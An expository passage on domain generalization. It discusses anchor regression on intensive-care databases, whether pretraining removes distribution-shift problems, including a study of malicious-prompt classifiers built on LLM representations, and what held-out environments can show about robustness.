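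*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, using data on 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine intensive-care databases. It tests anchor regression and a nonlinear extension, anchor boosting, which combines many decision trees. Both improved predictions notably, especially for the databases that differed most from the training data. Rockenschaub and colleagues had found in 2024 that many other methods for handling new environments offered little benefit over simple baselines in this setting.

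This pattern fits the theory of anchor regression. The method protects only against shifts in directions where the training databases already differ from each other, so the pattern also suggests that the new databases differed from the training ones partly in those directions.

The study also found that the best strategy depends on how many patients are available from the new hospital. With very few, it is best to use only external data, and with more, to refit the external model to the new patients. Once the new hospital has enough data of its own, the external data add nothing. Robustness to an unseen environment therefore matters most before the hospital has collected much data, which is also when it is hardest for the hospital to check whether the predictor works.

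### Does pretraining remove the problem?

Most current models start from a network pretrained on a very large dataset, often one with far more variety than the training environments. A held-out environment may therefore resemble some of the pretraining data. In DomainBed, ERM trained on three of the four styles in PACS reached 97.8% accuracy when the held-out style was photographs, but only 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. The network was pretrained on photographs, which probably explains part of the difference.

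*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends replacing the usual pretraining on labelled images with either label-free pretraining or training from scratch. It also recommends testing in several environments instead of one.

More varied data should help if a lack of environments is the main problem. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) proves a hardness result about how many training environments are needed for a small test error. The paper attributes the disappointing results on DomainBed to a shortage of training environments. PACS, for example, has only three training environments once the fourth is held out.

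Large pretrained models still lose accuracy in new environments. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal representations of large language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, holding out whole datasets revealed an accuracy gap of 8.4 percentage points. Seven standard remedies, most tested on the same model, changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

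One remedy removed directions in the representation that identified the source dataset, which lowered accuracy. *When Benchmarks Lie* attributes this to the same directions also carrying information about whether a prompt is malicious. Better remedies may exist, since the tuning was not exhaustive and the results concern one task. But the results do show that pretraining on a large dataset doesn't automatically separate stable information from information about the environment.

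Pretraining therefore seems to expose a model to more environments without removing the need for an assumption about environments it wasn't trained on. A model trained on millions of photographs may recognise a cow on a beach because some of them showed one, but it can't have learned how a particular hospital will change its treatment rules next year.

### What a held-out environment can show

In the heated room where nobody disturbed the thermometer, a researcher might hold out another environment that differs only in the heater's output. Testing there would correctly show that the average of heater and thermometer predicts better than the heater alone, but it wouldn't show how well the average predicts when the thermometer sticks.

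Generalizing from a successful test to other environments requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested one. If environments are independent draws from one distribution, success in one held-out environment is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. Nine successes out of nine lower this limit to 28%. Even that is too optimistic for a study that holds out each of nine hospitals in turn, because such a study tests nine different predictors, each trained on a different set of eight hospitals.

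A failure is easier to interpret. One environment with a large error is enough to refute a claim of robustness over any class that contains it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare an assumption about invariance to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody can prove but which has so far resisted attempts to refute it. The comparison flatters most predictors, since physicists have tested Newton's theory under far more varied conditions than three styles of drawing. (Newton's theory also fails under extreme conditions, such as very strong gravity.)

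A held-out environment is also a weaker test of robustness once researchers use it to choose settings. IRM succeeds on Coloured MNIST when researchers choose its settings using data from the test environment. This shows that good settings exist, but a user without data from the new environment wouldn't know which ones they are.

Researchers can learn more by holding out an environment in which a suspect mechanism changed. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. The change also has to be large enough. If the thermometer reads only slightly too high, a predictor that averages the heater and the thermometer is still more accurate than one that uses the heater alone.
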